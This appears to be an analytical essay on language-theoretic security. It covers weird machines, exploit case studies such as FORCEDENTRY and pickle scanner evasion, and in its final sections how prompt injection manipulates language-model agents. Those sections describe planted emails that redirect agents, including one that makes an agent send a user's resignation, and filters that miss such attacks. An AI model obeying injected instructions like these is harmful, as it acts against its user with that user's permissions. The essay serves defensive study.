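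An **exploit** is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. Dullien divides exploitation into choosing a suitable sane state to start from, entering a weird state, and sending the inputs that violate the property. A crash may involve a weird state, but it isn't an exploit unless it violates a security property in the specification. An exploit also doesn't have to make the target perform arbitrary computations. Researchers had often demonstrated the strength of an attack technique by proving it Turing-complete, but an attacker who wants one secret may need only a few instructions.

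### One flipped bit

The server's security property is roughly that nobody can get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this precise with a game. The attacker first commits to a strategy for choosing requests. The defender then draws a password and a secret at random. The attacker sends some requests, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker sends more requests. If the attacker makes n requests in total, the probability of obtaining the secret must be at most n/2<sup>32</sup>, the odds from guessing.

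Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server once, at any point after the defender has stored the pair, and flip a single bit of memory. The bit can be anywhere except the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. Most real attackers can do less, so a program that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones.

The effect depends on how the server stores its pairs. One version uses linked lists. Each record occupies three cells, for a password, a secret and a pointer (the address of the next record), and the server finds a password by following the pointers. The attacker first makes seven ordinary requests to store and retrieve pairs, which leave two of the attacker's records in cells 3 to 8 and the defender's record just after them. The attacker's first record points to the second, at cell 6. Flipping the lowest bit of that pointer changes 6 to 7, so the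 server starts reading the second record one cell too far along.

| Cell | Contents | Role before the flip | Role in the misread record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | None |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | Pointer | Pointer | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password of the defender's record | Pointer |
| 10 | Defender's secret | Secret of the defender's record | None |

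The attacker next sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The server finds a match, outputs the contents of cell 8 and frees the misread record. To free a record, the server writes the address of the next free one into the record's pointer cell. The misread record's pointer cell is now cell 9, so the server replaces the defender's password there with 12. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret. The attack takes nine requests, and nine guesses at the password would have had about a two in a billion chance of success.

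The other version keeps the pairs in a flat array of 5,000 slots and searches them one by one. This is slower, but there are no pointers to corrupt. Dullien proves it safe by showing that an attacker without the flip can achieve anything an attacker with it can, using at most 10,000 extra requests.

Most useful flips in the array lead to another sane state. They change a stored password or secret, or erase a pair by turning its password into zero. An attacker who knows the password can get the same effect with ordinary requests, by retrieving the pair and then storing the altered one. If the attacker doesn't know it, the altered password is just as hard to guess as the original. The server always puts a new pair in the first empty slot, so to alter a particular slot the attacker may have to fill up to 4,999 others with dummy pairs and later empty them, which takes up to 9,998 requests.

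A flip leads to a weird state in two cases, when it gives two pairs the same password or when it turns a stored secret into zero. In both cases the server either stays in a weird state of the same kind or returns to a sane one, and Dullien shows that an attacker can obtain every resulting output without the flip.

The array is much more robust because corrupting it usually produces a sane state, one that the server could have reached anyway. Filling the array with random numbers would produce a sane state about 99.7% of the time, because the only likely problem is that two of the 5,000 passwords coincide. But a random number in a pointer cell has only about a one in a million chance of being the address of a record, so corrupting a pointer almost always produces a weird state.

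The proof is a little weaker than Dullien's conclusion that the flip can't even double the attacker's chances. The emulation argument shows that an attacker who makes n requests succeeds with probability at most (n + 10,000)/2<sup>32</sup>. This is less than double the chance from guessing only if n is above 10,000. For a short attack the bound is about 1 in 430,000, still far below the near-certain success against the linked lists.

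Dullien's list of possible flips also omits those in empty slots. When the server deletes a pair, the code sets the password to zero but leaves the secret in memory. One flip could turn that zero into a password the attacker knows and make the deleted secret retrievable. In the game this doesn't help the attacker, because the defender never retrieves the secret. But a real user would, so the array version as written isn't safe for a server in normal use. Overwriting the secret on deletion would close this gap. Even a 45-line program with a published proof had such a gap, which suggests that this kind of guarantee would take a lot of work for ordinary software.

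### Consequences for the LangSec claim

Both versions of the server accept the same input language, which consists of any sequence of pairs of 32-bit numbers. A finite-state automaton can recognise this language, so the design satisfies the principle of least computational power about as well as any design could. A perfect recogniser in front of the linked-list version would still let through all nine of the attacker's requests, since each of them is valid. Whether a program is exploitable therefore depends on how it stores its data as well as on the power of its input language.

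A defender of LangSec could fairly reply that the bit flip didn't come from the input. LangSec is mainly about how inputs get a program into a weird state, and Dullien assumes that the attacker already has a way in. The example is consistent with the claim that overly complex input languages cause many of the bugs that let attackers in, but it counts against the claim that a simple input language gives little computing power to an attacker who gets in. The attacker's power came from the server's list-handling code. The server executed its own instructions in their normal order throughout, so defences that only stop attackers from diverting a program's flow of control wouldn't have detected the attack.

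The array version of the example also shows that it is sometimes possible to limit what an attacker can do after reaching the weird machine. This counts against the more pessimistic view in *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, which describes exploitability as an endemic property of the target. On that view, the programmer's initial error is only one of many ways into the same weird machine, and attackers will find others if it is fixed. Dullien does agree that an attacker with enough time to prepare will usually succeed, and that even very simple programs can offer enough to work with.

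In practice, it's hard to tell which programs are like the array. Dullien mentions flaws in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips caused by faulty memory hardware. In each case, many experts wrongly believed that attackers couldn't exploit the flaw. Dullien therefore prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program. Blocking a single attack technique is like banning one idiom in a programming language, because the attacker has to find a replacement only once and can then reuse it.

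### Rival definitions

Other researchers define weird machines without Dullien's states. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, had already formalized them for systems in which an untrusted program comes with a proof that it obeys a contract. In his account, the weird machine is the shadow execution that the proof doesn't rule out.

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) defines exploits in terms of a compiler, which translates a program from a source language into a lower-level target language. An attack, which is code or input in the target language, is an exploit of a program component if it makes the compiled component behave in a way that no code or input in the source language could make the original behave. The weird machine is the set of all such behaviours. For example, a source program might take an integer and look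 up the user with that number. If the compiled version pastes its input into a query as text, an SQL injection can fetch the whole table of users. No integer could do that in the source program, so the injection is an exploit.

With this definition, nobody has to write down the intended machine, because the source language determines what should be possible. It also covers some cases that Dullien's misses. Suppose a flaw takes a program directly from one sane state to another when the intended machine has no such transition. The program has done something unintended, but it never enters a weird state, so there is no exploit under Dullien's definition. Three of the five kinds of flip in Dullien's proof are transitions of this sort, and the proof has to deal with them separately.

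Paykin and colleagues also argue that Dullien's approach counts harmless behaviour as exploitation, for instance when a C program does something the language standard leaves undefined but still produces the result the programmer wanted. This is unfair to Dullien, who would call the program's state weird but would count it as exploitation only if it broke a security property.

Paykin and colleagues' own definition has the opposite problem, since it leaves out security properties chosen by the developer. If a program is supposed to print a natural number and an attacker makes it print a negative one, that is an exploit. A check that prints nothing for negative numbers doesn't help, because the source program always prints something, so printing nothing is also an exploit. Printing zero instead solves the problem. But a program that stores its users' passwords unprotected can count as unexploitable,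 because the source language permits it. They acknowledge this limitation.

The meaning of "weird machine" is still expanding. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) applies the term to systems that chain several processing stages, where an input passes through one stage intact and the next stage executes it. Each stage may be correct by itself. Applying Dullien's definition here would require an intended machine for the whole chain, which the developers of the separate stages may never have agreed on.

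In *Mismorphism*, Anantharaman, Kothari and colleagues look for the source of weird machines in people's beliefs. A mismorphism is a statement about a system that is true under one interpretation and false or uncertain under another. The interpretations may be those of the designer, the programmer, the user or an all-knowing observer. For example, "This code checks the length field" might be true in the designer's mind and false in reality. This is better seen as an account of how weird machines arise than as a competing definition, because people can be wrong about a program without giving an attacker anything to use.

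Anantharaman and colleagues classify eleven well-known vulnerabilities by the mistaken belief behind each, which allows a rough test of how often undecidability is to blame. Five involved a check that the program didn't perform, two involved code that treated partly checked input as fully checked, two involved parsers that interpreted the same input differently, and one involved a number that different parts of a program read as different types. All ten were failures at checks that a program could have made. Only the eleventh, in the search engine Elasticsearch, involved an input language that might have been undecidable. Elasticsearch ran scripts in a restricted environment, and attackers wrote scripts that escaped from it. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate their categories, so the proportions may not be typical.

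## What case studies of ordinary software show

If LangSec is right, real attacks should often exploit needlessly powerful input languages and disagreements between parsers, and simpler languages should prevent some of these attacks. Several well-documented cases fit this prediction. But people have also made some systems reasonably safe without simplifying their input languages.

### Computing power that attackers can borrow

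Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered an exploit called FORCEDENTRY on a Saudi activist's iPhone. The group concluded that the spyware company NSO Group had used the exploit since at least February 2021. The exploit worked without the victim clicking on anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, worked out how the attack got into the phone.

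Apple wanted animated GIFs in iMessage to loop forever, so iMessage processed any incoming file with a name ending in .gif before displaying the message. But the image library identified the format from the file's contents rather than its name, which gave senders access to over 20 image decoders. NSO sent a PDF named as a GIF, containing an image in JBIG2, a 1990s compression format for black-and-white scans. A JBIG2 image is a list of drawing commands. It stores each letter shape once and copies it wherever the letter occurs on the page. Further commands correct the copies by combining bitmaps with the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR.

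The decoder stored its count of letter shapes as a 32-bit number, and the attackers made the count so large that it wrapped round to a small one. The decoder therefore reserved too little memory for its list of shapes and wrote past the end. The attackers had arranged the neighbouring memory so that this changed the recorded height of the page to a huge number. Later drawing commands could read and write far outside the page's memory.

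The attackers still needed to calculate memory addresses, and JBIG2 has no scripting language. They applied the logical operations to single bits instead. XOR with 1 gives NOT, and AND followed by NOT gives NAND, from which one can build any logic circuit. Using over 70,000 drawing commands, they built a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator, and used it to start breaking out of the sandbox around the image-processing code. (Beer and Groß call this Turing-complete. Strictly, one pass through a fixed list of commands is a finite circuit, but the attackers didn't need more.)

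This case supports LangSec because iMessage accepted over 20 formats when it needed one, and because the exploited format's logical operations let the attackers build a computer. Ali, Locasto and Smith argue in *Weird Machines in Package Managers* that the bug would have been much less severe if the attackers had been unable to compute. But the bug was an unchecked addition, and one more check would have prevented it no matter how powerful the format was. Apple fixed the bug, reduced the number of formats that this code could reach, and moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor, a sandbox for incoming messages.

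Ali and colleagues also built a weird machine that needs no bug, using RPM, which installs software on Fedora and several other versions of Linux. Each RPM package has metadata describing its relationships to other packages, such as conflicts. The researchers used this metadata to run Rule 110, a Turing-complete system made of a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour was 1 in the previous step, unless the cell and both its neighbours were all 1. Each cell is an empty package, which counts as 1 if installed. The metadata makes RPM install a cell's package for the next step if the current package for that cell or either neighbour is installed, and the combinations that should give 0 are listed as conflicts. Each software update then computes one step. In an overnight test, the target machine accumulated over 25,000 packages without becoming unstable.

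The attacker in this experiment runs a software repository that the victim already uses, but can change only the metadata. Ali and colleagues concede that this is "perhaps contrived". The repository also has to supply new packages for every step. RPM followed its dependency rules throughout and the experiment broke no security property, so it isn't an exploit under Dullien's definition. The experiment does show that input which looks like simple description can carry a program, and that a scanner searching packages for malicious code could easily miss it. Ali and colleagues also argue that sufficiently complex designs necessarily contain unintended computing power, but one constructed example can't establish that.

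### Parsers that disagree

A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. By design, these instructions can import and call functions. Loading a stranger's file can therefore run the stranger's code, and Python's documentation warns against it. People do it anyway, mostly when sharing machine-learning models. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) cites a finding that monthly downloads of pickle-based models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

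Hugging Face uses scanners to warn about malicious files. Like network monitors, they work only if they interpret input the same way the target does. The pickle format has no official specification, and the standard version of Python includes three parsers for it. Two load files, one written in Python and a faster one written in C. The third, pickletools, only lists a file's instructions. The public scanners that Applegate and Kellas know of rely on pickletools.

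Applegate and Kellas looked for disagreements by fuzzing, or running software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Their tool generated valid pickle programs, usually of up to 20 instructions, and ran each one through all three parsers. It compared whether each parser raised an error and what the two loaders had stored in memory. In a week, the parsers disagreed on over 42 million files, which were instances of 13 distinct discrepancies. A shorter run with larger inputs found one more.

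Four of the 14 discrepancies are critical because they let malicious files past scanners. In one, the loaders accept numbers written in hexadecimal, but pickletools doesn't. When the researchers scanned a malicious file containing such a number, the scanner printed a parsing error and then reported no infected files, although both loaders ran the file's hidden command. Another involves the null character, as in the certificate attack of 2009. The C loader treats it as the end of a value, but the other two parsers raise an error.

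These disagreements between parsers are good evidence for the equivalence principle. As with the certificates, undecidability didn't cause them, since a specification could have stated whether hexadecimal numbers are allowed. In all four critical cases, pickletools raised an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. A scanner that rejected every file it couldn't parse would have blocked these attacks, along with some harmless files. But even if all the parsers agreed, the scanner would still have to determine whether the functions a file calls are dangerous. This step is much harder than parsing, and it is where the format's expressive power matters.

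Testing also missed some discrepancies. A researcher who spent 60 hours examining the three parsers by hand also found 14, ten of which testing had found. Together the two methods found 18, and each missed four of them.

### Cutting down PDF

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the Safe Documents programme, or SafeDocs, in 2018 to apply LangSec to existing file formats. DOT&E's *SafeDocs* (2023) describes one of the programme's aims as "safe sub-setting", or finding a simpler subset of a format that keeps the essential functions and lets programmers build verified parsers for it. PDF was the main test. According to DARPA (2023), the PDF standard is 1,000 pages long and relies on over 70 other documents. Most PDF software accepts files that break the standard, because other software does.

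The programme's researchers filed 117 corrections to ambiguous passages in the standard, and the standards body had approved solutions to 88 of them by June 2023. They also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable definition of the objects that a PDF file can contain. In *Daedalus*, Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024) describe a language for specifying file formats and a tool that generates parsers from the specifications. They used these to build a reference implementation of PDF. A red team (people who test a system by trying to break it) examined this and several other PDF parsers, and this was the only one without any known defects. The result is encouraging for generated parsers, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of a smaller format.

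DARPA's list of results doesn't include an industry-adopted safe subset of PDF. *Caradoc* (Endignoux, Levillain and Migeon, 2016) had already tried a stricter approach to PDF parsing. *PolyDoc* (Anantharaman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting tool supports only one compression method and is too strict compared with other PDF software, even after a step that relaxes its checks. Even an easily defined subset may be hard to adopt, because people already have files that fall outside it.

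*PolyDoc* also provides some of the better evidence for strict parsing. Its researchers collected 58,906 PDF files from a service that runs files through many malware detectors. They ran four PDF tools on the files inside a sandbox and compared the errors the tools reported with the detectors' ratings. Malicious files contained many more malformations than benign ones. This might be because exploits often need malformed input, or because attackers don't bother to tidy their files when PDF readers are so lenient. In the second case, attackers could adapt if strict parsers became common.

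Strict parsing doesn't stop attacks that use valid files. *Processing Dangerous Paths* (2021) describes attacks that use only legitimate features of PDF, and 26 of the 28 applications it tested were vulnerable to at least one. Some of these attacks leak personal data, and others run code on the victim's computer. Poll (2018), in *Strings Considered Harmful*, makes a similar point about SQL injection, where the database parses the attacker's query correctly. In such cases, attackers use a function that programmers built deliberately but exposed by accident. Because better parsers can't fix this, Poll proposes giving the interface less expressive power, as parameterised queries do, and labelling data in the program by its type and whether it comes from a trusted source. Reducing expressive power is in the spirit of LangSec, but labelling the source of data is a separate idea.

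### Running strangers' programs

Web browsers are a counterexample to the claim that a powerful input language makes a system impossible to secure. Almost every website sends programs in JavaScript, a Turing-complete language, and the browser runs them immediately. No recogniser could decide in general whether a script will do something harmful. Browsers instead limit what any script can do. A script from one site can't normally read another site's data, and it needs the user's permission to turn on the camera. The major browsers also run page content in processes with few operating-system privileges, so an attacker who takes over such a process still has to escape from it.

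This protection is imperfect. Beer and Groß describe a standard attack in which a script exploits a bug to access memory outside one of its arrays, then uses ordinary JavaScript to calculate where to write. The power of the language does help the attacker here, as LangSec predicts. Sandboxes can also fail, since NSO had a way out of the one its FORCEDENTRY exploit landed in. Still, billions of people use browsers every day, and browser makers have kept the risk low enough for online banking without giving up JavaScript.

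LangSec applies to part of this design. A confined process has to request actions such as opening a file from more privileged parts of the browser, which have to check its requests. These requests form a much smaller language than JavaScript, so they are easier to check. But confinement works only if the browser assigns the right permissions to each script. If a bank's website carelessly includes an attacker's text in a page, the browser may run a script in that text with all the permissions of the bank's own scripts. This is called cross-site scripting, and Poll groups it with SQL injection.

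### Defences against buffer overflows

Buffer overflows have been a serious problem since at least 1988, when the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet. Engineers responded mainly by changing compilers, operating systems, processors and programming languages.

| Defence | Where it operates | What it does | How attackers get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Compiler | Put a secret value in front of a function's return address and check it before returning | Overwrite something else |
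| Non-executable memory | Processor and operating system | Stops the processor from running data as code | Reuse code that is already loaded |
| Address randomisation | Operating system | Puts code and data in unpredictable places | Find out an address first |
| Pointer authentication | Processor | Signs pointers so that the program can detect forged ones | Substitute a pointer with a valid signature |
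| Memory-safe languages | Compiler and runtime | Prevent access outside a block of memory | Find bugs in code that the checks don't cover |

None of these defences makes the input language less powerful. A JBIG2 decoder written in a memory-safe language could accept exactly the same images as Apple's, but it would stop at the first attempt to write past the end of its list, and FORCEDENTRY would have failed there.

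These defences have not fully solved the problem. Ali and colleagues still count memory corruption among the most common ways to exploit software. FORCEDENTRY got past both pointer authentication and address randomisation. The pointers it wrote led to genuine objects of a related type, so a check on the object's type still worked. Address randomisation made the page's false height unpredictable, but every value it could take was large enough for the attack. Beer and Groß consider the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they have seen, which suggests that the defences had made attacks much harder. LangSec's supporters don't reject such defences. Bratus warns in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* that hand-written parsers are especially dangerous in languages without memory safety.

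### Whether complexity predicts vulnerabilities

These cases show that certain attacks and defences are possible, but not how common they are. Researchers wrote about FORCEDENTRY because somebody had used it, and chose RPM and pickle because they expected to find something. Few people publish a case study of a complicated parser that nobody has broken, or of a simple one that had a flaw because of an ordinary mistake. To test whether complexity causes vulnerabilities, researchers would have to compare many programs whose input languages differ in complexity, and control for the programs' size, their age and how hard people had looked for flaws.

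The figures that LangSec's supporters often quote don't show that complex input languages are to blame for vulnerabilities. According to the summary of a talk by Bratus, *DARPA SafeDocs*, DARPA and the research organisation MITRE estimate that 80% of software vulnerabilities have incorrect input validation as their root cause. Even if this is right, complexity may not be the cause. Bratus writes in *Best Practices* that examples of forgotten or badly implemented checks "abound" for both complex protocols and seemingly simple ones. DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) also claims that using the programme's tools would eliminate 80% of vulnerabilities in software that takes in data, but doesn't explain how the number was calculated.

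Broader surveys can reduce the problem of hand-picked cases. *Package Manager CWEs* (2026) reviews all the public security advisories its author could find for package managers, and reports that the same dozen or so kinds of failure recur across tools, often years apart. It also cautions that such counts measure what people report. At the field's annual workshop, LangSec (2026), Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith presented an expanded Chomsky hierarchy and used it to classify some real formats and protocols. Comparing such a classification with vulnerability counts would be a start, but it would still be hard to separate the effects of complexity and popularity. PDF, for example, is complicated, but it is also widely used, which gives attackers good reason to study it.

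## Whether the argument applies to language models

Few researchers have applied LangSec to language models. Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025), in *Research Report: AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, knew of only one earlier attempt, and in May 2026 a panel at LangSec's annual workshop was still discussing whether the theory can help AI. To apply the theory, one has to decide what its terms refer to in a model, which is fairly easy for "input language" and "recogniser" but not for "weird state".

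### Input language and recogniser

A model's input language is every string that fits in its context window, so no input is invalid. This matters because the input also acts as a program. An attacker has to work out what each request does to the memory of Dullien's small server, but a model will often work out the steps itself when given an English description of the result the attacker wants.

LangSec requires a program to recognise untrusted input fully before processing it. A language model has no stage at which this could happen. The tokeniser converts any text into tokens and rejects none of it. Training teaches a model to refuse some requests and ignore others, but this happens in the same computation that interprets the text, so the attacker's words influence whether the model trusts them. The LangSec objection to recognition code "scattered throughout the program" applies to models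 in an extreme form, because nobody can locate such code in them.

Developers can put a separate recogniser in front of the model, often a second model that classifies text as malicious or harmless. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), such filters usually miss well-developed attacks. OpenAI's example is an email that looks like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. The sender wants the reader's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system, and claims that the assistant is authorised to do so. A filter can't tell from the email whether the company has such a system or who runs it, so it can't determine whether the email is an attack. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie.

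### How many inputs there are

A model with 100,000 possible tokens and a context window of one million tokens has 100,000<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or 10<sup>5,000,000</sup>, possible inputs that fill the window. Shorter inputs add only about a thousandth of a percent. Because the total is finite, the halting problem is no obstacle, and one could in principle run the model on every input and record what it does. In practice there are far too many inputs. Running 10<sup>20</sup> tests a second for each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe, ever since the Big Bang, would have covered only about 10<sup>118</sup> of them.

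The texts that are safe for a model to act on are too numerous to list, and nobody can state a rule that identifies them. Strings of balanced brackets are also too numerous to list, but a short program can check them because their rule can be stated.

A developer can also check the input that has just arrived without checking every possible input, by running the model on it with its tools disconnected and seeing what it tries to do. The run will end, because the model does a limited amount of computation for each token and software can cap the number of tokens. If the model writes and runs programs of its own, nobody can predict in general what they will do, but a time limit makes this decidable again. After the run, the developer knows what the model will do but still has no criterion for judging whether it should. Sending a file to a certain address, for example, is right if the user asked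 for it and wrong if the request came from a web page.

### Weird states without an intended machine

Dullien defines a weird state by comparing the computer with an intended machine, but nobody has specified an intended machine for a general-purpose model. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe the desired behaviour in ordinary language, but no known function maps a network's internal activations to the states such a document would permit. Paykin and colleagues' alternative definition depends on what a program could do in its source language. That language must therefore have an exact meaning, which a system prompt in English lacks. *Foundations of Language Model Security*, the call for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, notes that the field has no shared formal definition of security for a language model.

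The best candidate for a weird state is probably the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. They found that a model represents injected text internally in much the same way as the trusted role it imitates, and that the degree of confusion, measured before the model produces any tokens, predicts whether an attack will succeed. The linked-list server behaved similarly after the bit flip, when it applied its normal rules to a record it had misread. However, role confusion comes in degrees, whereas a state in Dullien's scheme is either weird or not. A model could also correctly represent an email as an email and still carry out a request in it because the request looked like part of the job.

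A more basic difference is that an exploit makes a program do something outside its intended function, while an instruction-following model is intended to follow instructions in text. A prompt injection uses that intended function to make the model follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that experts describe the risk as "a feature not a bug".

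### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, suppose a print service can read every file on an office network. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does. The request is well formed, the service parses it correctly, and the file system correctly allows the service to read the file. The mistake is that the service relied on its own permissions instead of the employee's. A programmer can fix this by making the service check what the requester may read.

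In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) suggests viewing prompt injection in this way rather than as a form of code injection. For example, an email assistant has the user's permissions. If a stranger's message causes it to forward the user's files, the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised program, so a better parser wouldn't help.

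The fix for the print service works because each request comes from one identifiable person. But a model's action can depend on everything in its context window, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and ten emails. Nothing reliably records which of these texts caused the action, so the surrounding software can't tell whose permissions to check. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers can only reduce the risk and the damage.

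An agent's security depends heavily on whose permissions it uses. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, Constantin (2026) reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends giving an agent only its user's permissions and placing a policy check between the model and its tools. This would stop an employee from using a company-wide agent to read the payroll file. It would do much less to protect a user's own email, because the user, and therefore the agent, is allowed to forward it.

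David C cites a stricter rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could. The rule would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent the assistant from checking the user's calendar to answer the stranger's question about a meeting.

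The confused deputy describes indirect injection well but jailbreaks less well. When a user gets a model to explain something dangerous, the developer has failed to withhold one of the model's abilities, but the user isn't borrowing anyone else's access to files or accounts.

### Whether anyone can fully solve prompt injection

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security researcher Bruce Schneier compares prompt injection with a 1960s trick for making free phone calls. AT&T's network carried control signals along the same path as voices, so a caller could avoid paying by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone. A toy whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but the underlying weakness remained until a redesigned system, standard by the 1980s, sent control signals on a separate channel. Schneier attributes buffer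 overflows and SQL injection to the same mixing of data with commands.

Schneier argues that nobody can separate instructions from data in today's models, because their usefulness depends on data changing what they do. A telephone switch doesn't have to understand a conversation to connect it, so engineers could make it ignore voices, but a model that ignored an email couldn't summarise it. Even if the user's instructions arrived on a separate channel, the email would still have to influence the output, and the developer would have to limit it to the right kind of influence.

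David C makes the more technical argument that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, and parameterised queries enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can mark some text as data, or train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, but they are then imposing a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

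As it stands, this argument would also rule out separating code from data in a computer's memory, which contains only bytes with no inherent difference between the two. Engineers imposed a difference by marking parts of memory as non-executable. The more important difference between processors and models is that a processor executes an instruction at a definite moment, so the hardware can check the mark just beforehand. A model has no such moment, because every token of an email may affect the output slightly, and the model uses the same mechanism to summarise the email as to obey it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a simple check inside current models could work, but it doesn't show that no future design could have one. Schneier expects that someone will eventually find a way to separate instructions from data.

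Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, are less consistent. They call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but also write that nobody knows whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can be made immune. The second statement is easier to defend. The NeurIPS workshop call also leaves open the question of whether these weaknesses are inherent in current architectures or result from particular design choices.

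OpenAI sells agents and benefits when people trust them, but it doesn't promise a solution either. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that deterministic guarantees are "challenging". Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf, so untrusted text can reach the agent from almost any email, document or web page. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks it discovers, aiming to make attacks harder and more expensive.

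OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP's list puts prompt injection first for the third year running, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP argues that few clear cases reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent injections. This may be right, but the figures would look the same if practitioners overestimated the threat. Constantin reports that the 6,639 recorded incidents counted for only a quarter of the ranking, so it mostly reflects opinion.

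"Never fully solved" is a fairly weak claim by itself, since parameterised queries haven't eliminated SQL injection, because some client libraries implement them badly. But a developer who repairs such a library has good reason to believe that a visitor's text can no longer change a query, whatever it contains. Retraining a model on known attacks gives no comparable assurance that it will resist new ones. David C concludes that a language model may be unsuitable for any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

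### Checking what the model produces

Von Hippel and Miyazono locate the LangSec problem in a model's output, which avoids the task of recognising safe prompts. Some of this output belongs to a formal language. A structured output is text in a fixed format, such as a JSON object with certain fields, for another program to parse. A tool call is a structured command that makes software do something, such as query a database or send an email. Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, found that about 21.2% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. A conventional parser could therefore check some of the output in just over half of these requests.

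Von Hippel and Miyazono make a standard LangSec case about structured outputs. Developers have extended the parsers bit by bit as customers asked for features, and usually run them alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker could use prompt injection to make a model produce an object that exploits a bug in the parser. Many frameworks also don't guarantee the requested format. A developer may ask for a name and an age but receive something else, and the program then continues with an undefined name. They point to a technique by Willard and Louf that uses a pushdown automaton to keep a model's output within the automaton's language.

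Von Hippel and Miyazono want software to enforce policies on tool calls, such as "the database tool never deletes data". They describe an attack in which injected text makes a model write a harmful SQL query, which the tool then runs unchanged. A checker like Dejector could stand between the model and the database and accept only queries from a small, safe language. At LangSec's 2026 workshop, Hugo O'Connor presented a similar idea for messages between agents. O'Connor's message format, CBCL, lets agents define new vocabulary as they go, but keeps every message, including the definitions, within a deterministic context-free language.

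Checking a model's output against a grammar is the most direct application of LangSec to models, and it would prevent some serious attacks. It doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because a call that emails a file to an attacker can match the tool's grammar. A checker can enforce "never delete data" by looking at the call alone, but it can't enforce "send only what the user wanted sent" that way, because that rule depends on who asked. Free-text fields cause a further problem, because if one model's email goes to another model, the second model's input is as unrestricted as the first's. Nearly half of Maitai's requests involved neither structured outputs nor tool calls. If an injection makes a model write a misleading summary for a person to read, there may be nothing for a parser to reject.

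Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed five founders of AI start-ups. Four used structured outputs, one had developed a custom parser, four had security concerns, and none let AI change production systems autonomously. Von Hippel and Miyazono call these results anecdotal. Even if 45% of such companies allowed autonomous changes, five chosen at random would all say no about one time in twenty. These five weren't chosen at random, since they answered through the private social network of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The survey covered only the founders' practices and beliefs, so it can't show whether bad parsers cause security failures in AI systems.

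### The comparison with deceived people

People accept unrestricted language too. An office worker has no grammar for safe emails, and nobody has formally specified how an office worker should behave. Con artists exploit this, but companies can still employ people because they limit what a deceived employee can do. OpenAI gives the example of a customer service agent who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and others to make threats, so it uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. The cap works whether the agent is a person or a model. So even if a component that accepts any text can always be deceived, it may still be possible to secure the system around it.

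OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, although it adds that this won't always be feasible or worthwhile. Schneier and Raghavan are more sceptical. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because of instincts about risk, experience of whom to trust, and workplace procedures such as asking a manager. When something seems wrong, a person tends to stop and reconsider, whereas models tend to make a decision anyway. Schneier and Raghavan accept that this is partly due to how developers train models, so it may change. They also acknowledge that people sometimes fail badly, as when a man who pretended on the phone to be a police officer persuaded restaurant managers in the 1990s and 2000s to strip-search their employees.

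For the drive-through, they propose training an agent narrowly on the language of ordering food and having it refer everything else to a manager. This is essentially the LangSec remedy of making the input language smaller. It is plausible for a restaurant, but the result is no longer a general-purpose assistant.

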